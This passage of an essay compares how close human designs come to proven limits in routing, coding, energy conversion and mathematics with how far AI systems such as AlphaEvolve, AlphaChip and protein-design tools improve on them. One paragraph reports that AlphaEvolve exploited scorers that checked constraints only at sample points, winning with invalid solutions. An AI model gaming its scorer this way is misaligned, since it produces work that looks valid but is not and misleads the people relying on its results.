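In 1996 the psychologists James MacGregor and Tom Ormerod gave people sets of points, 10 in one experiment and 20 in another, and asked them to draw the shortest round trip through each set. The participants' routes were close to the best known ones. Three standard heuristics produced routes that were about ten times further from the best known.

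MacGregor and Ormerod's explanation relies on the fact that the shortest tour never crosses itself, because uncrossing two legs always saves distance. The shortest tour therefore visits the points on the outer boundary in their order around it, and the solver only has to decide where to fit in the points inside. They predicted that problems with more interior points would be harder, and their results supported this. But *Planning Your Route* cites an experiment by Vickers and colleagues in which people did worse when more of the points lay on the boundary, so it is still unclear what makes a tour hard.

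People also cope well with more points. According to *Planning Your Route*, Graham and colleagues found that the time people need grows in proportion to the number of points, while the gap to the optimum grows very slowly. *Vaximap*, a study of software for planning vaccination visits to housebound patients, uses a model of human performance from earlier experiments to estimate that human tours are less than 5% above the optimum for up to 25 stops. The classic experiments went up to 120 points. The online game *PathGame* collected 16,053 tours through 10 to 196 points, but its players had limited time, so their tours are a poor guide to the best people can do.

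Practice helps up to a point. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) gave 28 people 28 instances of the traveling salesman problem, told them the length of each tour they drew and let them try again as often as they liked. Their tours improved, and when they changed a tour, they were more likely to keep legs that belonged to the optimal tour than legs that did not, although they could not know which were which. After many attempts, this tendency weakened.

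A person who plans 25 stops by eye therefore has less than 5% headroom. Much of this skill is probably visual, and someone given 20 points as a table of 190 distances would presumably do far worse. But people usually find their best solutions with a computer. Helsgaun's program found the optimal tour of the 81,998 Korean bars before anyone proved it optimal, so the headroom there was zero.

### Engineering close to the limit

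Phones and disks add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed how little redundancy is necessary. Suppose a channel flips each bit at random with probability 1/8. Out of 1,000 bits, about 125 arrive wrong, and there are about 2⁵⁴⁴ likely error patterns. Recovering the message also identifies which pattern occurred, which uses up about 544 of the 1,000 bits and leaves at most about 456 for the message.

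This maximum rate, 0.456, is the channel's *capacity*. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, recall that at every rate below capacity, there are codes whose probability of error shrinks to zero as the blocks of bits get longer, while at every rate above it, the probability of error tends to one for any code.

For radio signals in random noise, engineers usually express a code's gap from the theoretical limit as extra transmitting power. In 1993 a turbo code came within about 17% of the minimum power. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that needed less than 1% more than the minimum, but it used blocks of ten million bits, which would delay a phone call too much. Codes with shorter blocks need more power, partly because the theoretical minimum is higher for short blocks.

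The limit for transformers and motors is simpler: by conservation of energy, neither can put out more than it takes in.

A wind turbine can't extract all the energy in the wind, because air that stopped behind the rotor would block the air that followed. If the wind leaves at a fraction *b* of its original speed, the rotor takes a share

½(1 + *b*)(1 − *b*²)

of the energy that would otherwise have flowed through its area. This is largest when *b* is 1/3, where it equals 16/27, or 59.3%. The result is called the Betz limit, after Albert Betz, who published it around 1920.

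A *single-junction* solar cell uses one semiconductor to turn light into electricity. Photons below a certain energy, the material's *band gap*, pass through it. Photons above it are absorbed, but their excess energy turns into heat. A material with a smaller gap therefore absorbs more of the light but loses more of the absorbed energy as heat. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the best compromise, also allowing for the light that any cell must emit. For the standard spectrum of sunlight, their limit on efficiency is 33.7%. Silicon's limit is lower, about 29.4%, because its gap is not ideal and it has further losses.

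| Quantity | Limit | Best result | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to send a message through random noise | Shannon's minimum | 0.9% above the minimum | 0.9% less power |
| Output of a large transformer | 100% of the input | about 99.7% | 0.3% more output |
| Output of a large motor | 100% of the input | about 99.1% | 0.9% more output |
| Silicon solar cell | 29.4% of the sunlight | 27.8% (2025) | 6% more output |
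| Single-junction cell, any material | 33.7% of the sunlight | 29.1% | 16% more output |
| Wind turbine | 59.3% of the wind's energy | about 50% | 19% more output |

Premise 3, that the best attainable solutions are only slightly better than human ones, is true of every row in this table if 19% counts as slight. The figures depend on what one measures. A transformer that loses 0.3% of its input can gain only about 0.3% in output, but its losses could in principle fall by almost 100%. That reduction would matter for cooling the transformer but would hardly change the electricity bill.

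### Engineering far from the limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Erasure turns two possible states of a memory into one, which lowers the memory's entropy, so the entropy of its surroundings has to rise by at least as much. The minimum heat released is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a logic gate on a modern chip takes very roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules, tens of thousands of times as much.

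Present kinds of chip may be unable to close much of that gap, because they have to charge wires and keep their transistors reliable. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that such chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. The estimate is uncertain, but even a tenth of that improvement would be far more than a better transformer could provide.

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, can't work faster than diffusion brings them molecules to work on. This limits their efficiency (the reaction rate per unit of concentration, when the molecules are scarce) to between about 10⁸ and 10⁹ per molar per second. In 2011 Arren Bar-Even and colleagues surveyed measurements of several thousand enzymes and found a typical value of about 10⁵, 1,000 to 10,000 times below the limit. A few enzymes come close to it.

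These enzymes evolved rather than being designed by humans, and natural selection often didn't favor faster versions. If another step in the cell's chemistry is the bottleneck, a faster enzyme doesn't speed up the overall process. In other cases, extra speed has a drawback. Rubisco, which plants use to capture carbon dioxide, handles only a few molecules a second, but faster versions tend to react more often with oxygen instead. The diffusion limit doesn't account for such tradeoffs, so it may greatly overstate how much a designer could gain.

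Matrix multiplication is harder to judge. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes *n*³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered it to about 2.371. Every method must read the entries, which takes time proportional to *n*², and nobody has proved a lower bound that grows faster. For tables with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.371 is about 30 times *n*².

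The thirtyfold gap is not a reliable measure of how much improvement is possible. The algorithms with the lowest exponents have constant factors so large that nobody uses them, so the methods used in practice are further from *n*² than the best theoretical ones. But a method close to *n*² may not exist. Most of the World Tour gap probably came from a weak bound, but nobody knows how much of this gap does.

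### Getting around a limit

In 2025 the manufacturer LONGi reported a solar cell with an efficiency of 34.85%, above the Shockley–Queisser limit of 33.7%, which applies to cells with a single light-absorbing material. LONGi's cell has a layer of perovskite, a material with a large band gap, on top of silicon. The perovskite converts high-energy photons with less waste than silicon would and lets the rest through to the silicon.

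Adding layers to a solar cell raises the theoretical limit on its efficiency as well as the efficiency achieved. With an unlimited number of layers, the limit is about 68% in ordinary sunlight. The best multilayer cells have reached just under 40%, so their efficiency could still rise by about 70% in relative terms, compared with 16% for single-junction cells. The most efficient multilayer cells are too expensive for most roofs.

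Radio engineers did something similar in the 1990s by using several antennas at each end. For a channel with random noise, Shannon's formula gives a capacity of log₂(1 + *S*) bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, where *S* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If *S* is 1,000, the capacity is about 10 bits, and doubling the power adds only one more. But if the transmitter and receiver have four antennas each, the transmitter can send four different streams of data at once on the same frequency. The signals bounce off walls and reach each receiving antenna in a different mixture, so the receiver can separate the streams by solving four equations for four unknowns. Under ideal conditions, this raises the capacity to about 40 bits with the same total transmitting power. In open country, where the signals all take nearly the same path, the mixtures are too similar and the gain is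 much smaller.

There are ways around other limits too. The energy a wind turbine collects is proportional to the area its blades sweep, so lengthening the blades by 9% would gain as much energy as perfecting the rotor. Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid it, though nobody has built a competitive one.

How easily someone can get around a limit depends on the limit's assumptions. Conservation of energy requires almost none, so no redesign will produce a transformer that puts out 101% of the energy it takes in. The Betz limit applies only to a rotor of a given size in open air, and the Shockley–Queisser limit applies only to a solar cell made of one material that gets at most one electron from each photon.

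People may also want something the limit doesn't cover. The price of solar modules per watt fell by more than 99% between 1976 and 2019. Nobody could have predicted this from a limit on efficiency, because most of the saving came from cheaper manufacturing. Far more improvement was possible for a planner who wanted cheap electricity than for one who cared only about efficiency.

### Limits that tightened in 2026

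The gap between the best human solution and the proven limit can also narrow when someone proves a tighter limit, even if nobody improves the solution. In August 2026 OpenAI announced new upper bounds on error-correcting codes and sphere packings, among the ten results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to the company, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments and people helped turn them into papers.

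The bounds on codes concern worst-case errors, where an adversary chooses which bits to flip. A code can correct any pattern of fewer than 125 errors in 1,000 bits if every two of its codewords differ in at least 250 places. The number of codewords that can be this far apart determines the highest possible rate. A simple counting argument from the 1950s shows that codes with a rate of 0.189 exist, and nobody has found a general way to beat that rate. The best upper bound at this distance had been 0.354 since 1977.

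That bound comes from a relaxation Philippe Delsarte introduced in the early 1970s. For any code, one can list the average number of codewords at each distance from a given codeword. These numbers add up to the size of the code. Delsarte found linear inequalities that every such list satisfies, so the largest total they allow is at least the size of the largest code, although the list that reaches it may not belong to any real code.

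Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, explains the old and new proofs in geometric terms. A classical proof gives each codeword a direction in a space with very many dimensions, chosen so that codewords far apart have nearly perpendicular directions. The number of dimensions then limits the number of codewords. In the example, Barg's formulas give about 2³⁵⁵ dimensions and hence about 2³⁵⁵ codewords, if one ignores factors that matter less as codes get longer. (A refinement from 1977 lowers this to 2³⁵⁴.)

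OpenAI's proof gives each codeword a subspace instead of one direction. This requires a larger space, with about 2³⁸⁸ dimensions, but each codeword takes up about 2³⁸ of them, so at most about 2³⁵⁰ codewords fit. That lowers the upper bound on the rate from 0.354 to 0.350.

Within weeks, *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* (Gay, Jeronimo and Liu, 2026) tightened some of the bounds further. In September, *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π* (Salmon, 2026) gave the exact limit of Delsarte's method for one distance, and in October *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (Salmon, 2026) gave it for all distances. In the example, the limit is a rate of 0.3496. A much better upper bound will require a different method.

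All this work lowered the maximum possible improvement in the rate only from 87% to 85%. When the same share of bits is wrong but the errors are random, codes can come close to a rate of 0.456. Engineers mostly face random errors, so the large gap for worst-case errors matters little to them.

The bound on codes has been checked more than most AI-generated proofs. Alrabiah and Guruswami report that they had reached their own improvement before OpenAI's announcement, using a different argument based on quantum communication channels. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, suggested the crucial channel to them. Barg, who was not involved in either project, rewrote OpenAI's proof of the simpler bound in the language of coding theory and showed that the two groups' formulas for it are identical. He calls the improvement "small but conceptually important". OpenAI also published Lean proofs of its results,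 but it produced these itself.

The sphere-packing problem asks what share of space identical balls can fill without overlapping. It is closely related to coding, because a signal can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, and a ball around it as the noise the receiver should tolerate. The densest packings are known in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 8 and 24, so no improvement is possible there. In high dimensions, OpenAI's result is the first improvement in the general upper bound on density since 1978, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. It lowers the bound in *d* dimensions from about 2^(−0.599*d*) to 2^(−0.6044*d*), a factor of about 40 in 1,000 dimensions.

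Salmon's formula for points on a sphere gives the new exponent as a limiting case. This supports the exponent, although his work is also a preprint and relied heavily on AI. *Improved lattice-packing bounds in small dimensions* (2026) tightens the bound in many dimensions up to 91, but only for packings whose centers form a regular grid.

The densest packings proved to exist are far less dense than the new upper bound. *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound* (Vanoni, Guo and Torquato, 2026) cites Boaz Klartag's recent proof of packings with a density of at least a constant times *d*²/2^*d*. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that some researchers think this might be close to optimal. Vanoni and colleagues argue that much denser, disordered packings exist. If a conjecture by Torquato and Frank Stillinger is true, some packings match the new upper bound's exponent. The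 room for improvement in 1,000 dimensions would then be a factor of more than 2³⁰⁰, whereas there is very little if Klartag's packings are close to optimal.

### Which fields have little headroom

In the fields with little room left for improvement, designers have spent decades improving one quantity that they can easily measure, and well-understood physics or mathematics sets a limit that real designs can approach. Examples include electrical transformers, motors, error-correcting codes for random noise, and delivery routes.

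Decades of work on one quantity don't guarantee a solution known to be close to the best possible. Mathematicians have studied codes for worst-case errors since about 1950, and they still don't know whether the gap between the best known codes and the proven bounds comes from poor codes or weak bounds. Logic gates have a known physical limit, Landauer's bound, and industry has spent enormous sums improving them. But they also have to be fast, reliable and cheap to make, and they still use far more energy than the limit.

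Fields with known limits are also a biased sample. Calculating a limit requires a precise aim and an understanding of what constrains it, and people who have both can usually also design well. Nobody has a comparable bound for a military campaign, a negotiation or a research program. Near-perfect transformers are therefore no evidence for premise 3 in those fields, although the headroom there could still be small, for example if the outcome depends mostly on luck or on facts that no planner can find out.

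A system can have a lot of room for improvement even when each of its parts has little. A power company whose transformers lose 0.3% of the energy they handle and whose motors lose 1% could still have built its power stations in the wrong places.

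## How far AI-discovered designs improve on the best human ones

A proven limit shows how much room for improvement there could be, and a better design shows how much there was at least.

### Propose, score, vary

Many systems that find such designs use the same loop. In AlphaEvolve, which also found the gadgets for hardness proofs described earlier, a person supplies a problem description, a starting program and a second program that scores results. The system shows a language model some of the better programs found so far, with their scores, and prompts it to change a program (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It then runs the changed program, scores the result and stores both in a database, from which it draws the next examples. The database also keeps programs that differ from the best ones, because a search that only varies the current best program can easily get stuck.

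For many of its mathematical records, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a design, rather than evolving the design directly. Each program receives the best design so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

The score has to be easy to obtain because the loop needs thousands of attempts. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand. The score also has to be reliable, because the loop selects whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, found that AlphaEvolve exploited scoring programs that checked a condition only at sample points. For example, if a function must never be negative but the scorer checks it at only 1,000 points, a function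 that dips below zero between those points may score better than every valid one.

People still contribute a lot. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours to set up a typical problem, but subject experts got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

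AlphaEvolve can find a better design when told that one is possible. In one problem, it had to remove as many points as possible from a finite plane of *q*² points without violating a geometric condition. At first it could remove only on the order of *q* log *q* points. After Georgiev and colleagues told it that removing about *q*^1.5 was possible, it eventually did so.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

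Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks, so using the method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48, and called this the first improvement in 56 years.

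Whether it was the first depends on what counts. In the late 1960s Shmuel Winograd had published a method that also takes 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂.

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so it needs two of the long products on the right, which makes 32 in total. The products *x*₁*x*₂ depend only on the row and the products *y*₁*y*₂ only on the column, so the method computes them once for each row and column. This adds 8 products for the rows and 8 for the columns.

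Winograd's identity requires *y*₁*y*₂ to equal *y*₂*y*₁, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. The method therefore can't treat a large matrix as a 4-by-4 matrix of blocks, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's can. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed but could not be applied recursively. In 2022, a specialized DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had also found a recursive method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic with the two values 0 and 1. DeepMind's claim is therefore correct for recursive methods in ordinary arithmetic, but misleading without that qualification.

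AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes several ordinary multiplications. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) presented a version that needs only fractions.

The saving in multiplications is 2% for a 4-by-4 matrix and grows with size, because it recurs at every level of blocks. But the method also needs more additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total number of operations for *n*-by-*n* matrices to about 5.67*n*^2.7925, compared with about 5*n*^2.8074 for a comparable version of Strassen's method. Ignoring smaller terms, the new method needs fewer operations only above about 4,500 rows, and it saves about 3% at 45,000 rows.

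AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38, improved on it for 14, and fell short on the other two. The 14 improvements reduced the number of multiplications by 1.3% to 4.5%.

### Balls around a ball

The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is six in two dimensions and 12 in three. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 balls for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov found one with 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve then found one with 593, a gain of 0.17%.

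Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues then raised the record to 604 on EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and discuss them (*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, 2026). One agent took another's arrangement of 594 balls, which still overlapped slightly, and reduced the overlaps to less than 10⁻⁵⁰. The numbers describing the angles between balls were all very close to whole numbers, so the agent rounded them and got an exact arrangement with no overlap. The same method worked for up to 600 balls, and all of these arrangements had 496 balls in common. This suggested a hidden structure, and searching for ways to extend it led to 604 balls.

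The AI-discovered arrangement improves on the best human one, Ganzhinov's, by 2.0%. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) gives a proven upper limit of 868, so the best possible arrangement is between 2% and 47% better than Ganzhinov's.

Gains in higher dimensions have been smaller. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a system of AI agents to set records in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. The largest improvement was 1.0%, in dimension 39. In dimension 49, they added 16 balls to the previous record of 52,430,140. People and simpler methods also set records in the same period. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) credits Cohn and Li with improving the records in every dimension from 17 to 21. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) reports gains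 from a greedy method followed by local search.

### How often and by how much

The following table shows how often the systems beat the previous record, which in the last row was usually AlphaEvolve's own.

| Study | Problems | Improved | Matched | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novikov and colleagues, open mathematical problems | over 50 | about 20% | about 75% | about 5% |
| Novikov and colleagues, matrix sizes | 54 | 14 | 38 | 2 |
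| Georgiev and colleagues | 67 | "several" | "most" | some |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 15 | 11 | 4 not improved | |

Novikov and colleagues think many of the solutions that AlphaEvolve matched but did not improve were already optimal. In other cases, a better solution may exist that neither people nor AlphaEvolve has found.

Most of the improvements are tiny. The nine that Novikov and colleagues illustrate range from 0.0005% to about 1.5%. The median of the 11 improvements on EinsteinArena is 0.11%. The largest of these, 8%, was on a problem related to prime numbers. Bianchi and colleagues used an AlphaEvolve result as the previous best for that problem, but they say people already knew much better solutions.

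For three problems, a proven limit shows how much improvement was possible:

| Problem | Best human result | Best AI result | Gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 | 604 | 2.0% | 47% |
| First autocorrelation inequality (smaller is better) | 1.50992 | 1.50286 | 0.5% | 15% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (smaller is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380868 | 0.015% | 0.5% |

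The overlap problem is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that the most common difference between members of the two groups occurs as rarely as possible. Since 2025, at least four AI systems have improved the result, by a total of 0.015%. No agent could gain more than 0.5%, so premise 3 is right about this problem. For the other two problems, the limits may be weak, or there may be much better designs that nobody has found.

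The human baselines vary in strength. Generations of researchers worked on matrix multiplication. By contrast, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that one contributor, Cantrell, had found most of the best known solutions for packing circles of different sizes into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Berthold and colleagues wrote the conditions of several packing problems as equations and inequalities and ran two general-purpose solvers on them for a few hours. This approach improved on some of AlphaEvolve's results shortly after they appeared, and it has since set many other records. So anyone using existing software could have made some of AlphaEvolve's gains. Georgiev and colleagues concede that more traditional methods could probably have matched some of them.

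Systems that use language models have since improved again. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) reports that its designs, after light human adjustments, match or exceed those of the solvers. The loop is also cheap to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems with open-source software, and *EvoX* (2026) did so on 5 of 7. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten records for $28, using a single script.

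### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well. With a spacing of 1, each point deep inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². It has 32 at distance √1105, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways. Shrinking the grid until √1105 becomes one unit gives about 16 unit-distance pairs per point. Larger grids can use distances that occur more often, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better than a square grid.

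OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, which contain more numbers of the same size and so give more pairs of points at the same distance. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Will Sawin explained that obvious versions of this idea fail because taking ever larger pieces of one number system only leads back to Erdős's result. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer system at each step.

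For infinitely many values of *n*, the new arrangements of *n* points have at least *n*^1.014 unit-distance pairs, up to a constant factor. The original proof showed only that some exponent above 1 was possible, and Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) gave this value. The number of pairs per point therefore grows by about 1% each time the number of points doubles, whereas in the grid the percentage gain from each doubling shrinks towards zero.

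The advantage appears only for extremely large sets. The grid gives roughly *n*^(0.69/ln ln *n*) pairs per point, and by this estimate that is more than the new arrangements are proven to give until *n* has about 10²¹ digits. Much better arrangements may also exist. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, notes that the best upper bound on the total number of pairs is still *n*^(4/3), from 1984.

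Unlike the previous results, this one is a new kind of design, and the model found it without a scoring loop. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, 2026), the model generated the mathematical argument in one shot. It also did something that specialists had had 80 years to try. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, listed what a person would have needed to find it, a combination few people had: a lot of time, a willingness to bet against Erdős, the idea of using other number systems, and knowledge of a specialized branch of number theory.

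The result is weak evidence of how often this happens, because OpenAI tried its models on a collection of Erdős's problems and announced the most striking success. Bloom had expected AI to make progress on some of the problems in his list of the ten best, but not within a month of publishing it.

### Google's computers

Google has used AlphaEvolve to assign jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine whose memory is full can't take more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing a machine. If a job would use a share *c* of a machine's free processors and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

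−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3, because both shares are one half. A machine with 20 processors and 5 gigabytes free scores about −9. Putting the job there would leave 18 processors with only 1 gigabyte between them. The last two terms penalize such imbalances.

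Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, compared with the rule it replaced. They scored candidates in a simulator, tested the best one on more recent data, and confirmed the gain after deployment.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a *kernel*, a low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. It found a way of dividing up the matrices that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version. Total training time fell by only 1%, so the kernel had probably taken about 5% of that time. Optimizing the kernel took days instead of months. AlphaEvolve made a second kernel 32% faster. In a third project, it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a Google chip, but existing design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

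Google took these measurements itself, but the baselines were working systems that engineers had been paid to improve. A 23% gain over expert work shows that a well-studied component can still have a lot of room for improvement.

### Chip layout

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network could arrange the large components of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could take months. The network, later named AlphaChip, places one component at a time. A program then scores the finished layout by estimated wire length and crowding, and training makes the network more likely to repeat high-scoring choices.

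Other researchers disputed the comparison. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method from Google's published code and descriptions. In their tests, commercial software and a well-tuned version of *simulated annealing* usually did better than the rebuilt method. Simulated annealing is a local search method from the 1980s that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. Critics also pointed out that Google had not released the chip designs behind its main results.

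Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had skipped training the network on other chips beforehand, a step central to the method, and had used far less computing power. They also objected that the test chips used older technology. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip's layouts for parts of three generations of Google's AI chips had 3.2% to 6.2% less wire than layouts by Google's engineers.

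The two sides measured different things. Google's figures suggest that AlphaChip modestly improved on the work of Google's own engineers on its own chips, and did so much faster. They don't show that AlphaChip beats the best conventional software given the same time and computers. Shorter wires also don't translate directly into a faster chip.

### Protein binders

A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block a virus from entering a cell. Designers propose many candidates, and a laboratory tests which ones attach. The *hit rate* is the share of candidates that attach.

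In 2022 David Baker's group published a method, based on physical modeling, for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. It worked for a dozen targets, but the group had to test tens of thousands of candidates for each, and usually well under 1% attached. In 2023 the group followed it with RFdiffusion, a neural network that starts with a random cloud of atoms and gradually turns it into a protein shape that fits the target. The group tested 95 candidates for each of five targets, and 19% attached, which it put at about a hundred times the earlier rate. BindCraft, which runs AlphaFold in reverse to find a sequence predicted to attach, had a reported average success rate of 46% across its targets.

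If each candidate succeeds independently, a hit rate of 0.1% means testing about 3,000 proteins for a 95% chance of at least one hit, which is more than a small laboratory can make and test. At 19% it takes 15 proteins, and at 46% it takes 5, which a small laboratory can manage.

The hit rates aren't strictly comparable, because teams choose different targets and differ on how strongly a design must attach to count as a hit. But no plausible difference in counting explains a rise from well under 1% to tens of per cent. Part of this hundredfold gain came from using AlphaFold to discard poor candidates before testing, a step that alone had raised the hit rate almost tenfold in a separate study.

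A higher hit rate mainly means reaching the same quality with less testing, but some evidence suggests that quality improves too. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaProteo had produced binders that attached to seven targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than the best earlier designs. It failed on an eighth target, a protein involved in arthritis. These are the developers' own results, and a strong binder is still far from being a safe and effective drug.

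Protein design is the clearest exception to premise 3 among these cases. The earlier designers were experts with good software, yet AI improved on their results by a large factor. The design loop also depends less on perfect scoring than in the other cases. AlphaFold's predictions are often wrong, but researchers make the final selection through laboratory tests.

### Programming contests

In all the cases so far, the developers chose the problem and decided when to publish. Contests avoid some of this selection, because everyone gets the same new problem at the same time. The Japanese company AtCoder runs contests on optimization problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as routing and scheduling. Contestants submit programs, which AtCoder scores on unseen instances. The shorter contests last four hours and often attract around a thousand people.

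In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI and AtCoder turned 40 past contests into a benchmark called ALE-Bench. Sakana's system, ALE-Agent, has a language model write a program, test it and revise it repeatedly. It came 21st in a live contest that May. In July AtCoder held a ten-hour final in Tokyo for twelve of the best human contestants, and an OpenAI system came second to Przemysław Dębiak, who scored about 9.5% more. In December ALE-Agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people, at a cost of about $1,300.

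First place doesn't show how large the lead was, and a company may enter several contests and publicize only its best result. A short time limit also favors the agent, which can write and test hundreds of versions in four hours, while a person may manage a few dozen. Dębiak's win came in the longer contest, and AtCoder also holds contests that last more than a week, in which people have time to try many more ideas. A win in four hours therefore shows that the system finds a good program sooner than its opponents, who might have found an equally good one with more time.

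## Satisficing: when good enough is enough

Many tasks only need a solution that meets some standard, unlike a programming contest, where the highest score wins. A person selling a house, for example, may take the first offer that reaches their price. Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, built a theory of choice around this behavior in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955).

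Economists usually assumed that people know all their options, work out the consequences and pick the best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complicated situations. In his example, a seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and any lower offer as unsatisfactory. That price is the seller's *aspiration level*. The seller considers offers one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises if good offers come easily, but if they are scarce it falls, so the search eventually ends. The seller can instead keep the same level and look for more buyers, which Simon regarded as the more persistent response.

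Simon argued that a seller may have to accept or reject an offer of $16,000 before an offer of $25,000 arrives, even though any seller would prefer the larger amount. He also allowed a separate standard for each thing a person cares about. Someone looking for a job can set minimum standards for salary and climate without deciding how much salary a sunny day is worth.

Simon tested satisficing on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences. He looked for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

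He introduced the word *satisficing* in a second paper in 1956. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) recount in *Satisficing* that this paper showed how an organism with very limited mental abilities could survive. Suppose one place in 10,000 has food, each step brings 1,000 new places into view, and an animal can take 100 steps before it is too weak to reach food. If it wanders at random until it sees food, its chance of finding none in time is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A cleverer animal might eat sooner, but it would hardly be more likely to survive.

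### Good enough, near-optimal and worth the cost

Satisficing differs from approximation, which aims to get close to the optimum, and from optimization that accounts for search costs. Suppose a seller gets one offer a week for a house, equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000, and each week costs the seller $2,000.

A seller who wants to come within 5% of the highest possible offer must hold out for $285,000. One who counts the cost of waiting should accept $280,000, because the next offer has a one in five chance of beating that, by $10,000 on average. The expected gain from waiting another week is therefore $2,000, which is what the week costs. A satisficing seller might accept $270,000 because that is enough to pay off the mortgage and buy the next house.

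| Lowest offer accepted | Average wait (weeks) | Average price | Left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 1 | $250,000 | $248,000 |
| $270,000 | 3.3 | $285,000 | $278,300 |
| $280,000 | 5 | $290,000 | $280,000 |
| $285,000 | 6.7 | $292,500 | $279,200 |
| $295,000 | 20 | $297,500 | $257,500 |

The satisficing seller does only 0.6% worse than the best result, without knowing the range of offers. But doing this well depends on setting a reasonable standard. Holding out for $295,000 costs 8%, and a seller who insisted on $310,000 would never sell.

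### Whether it is optimizing under another name

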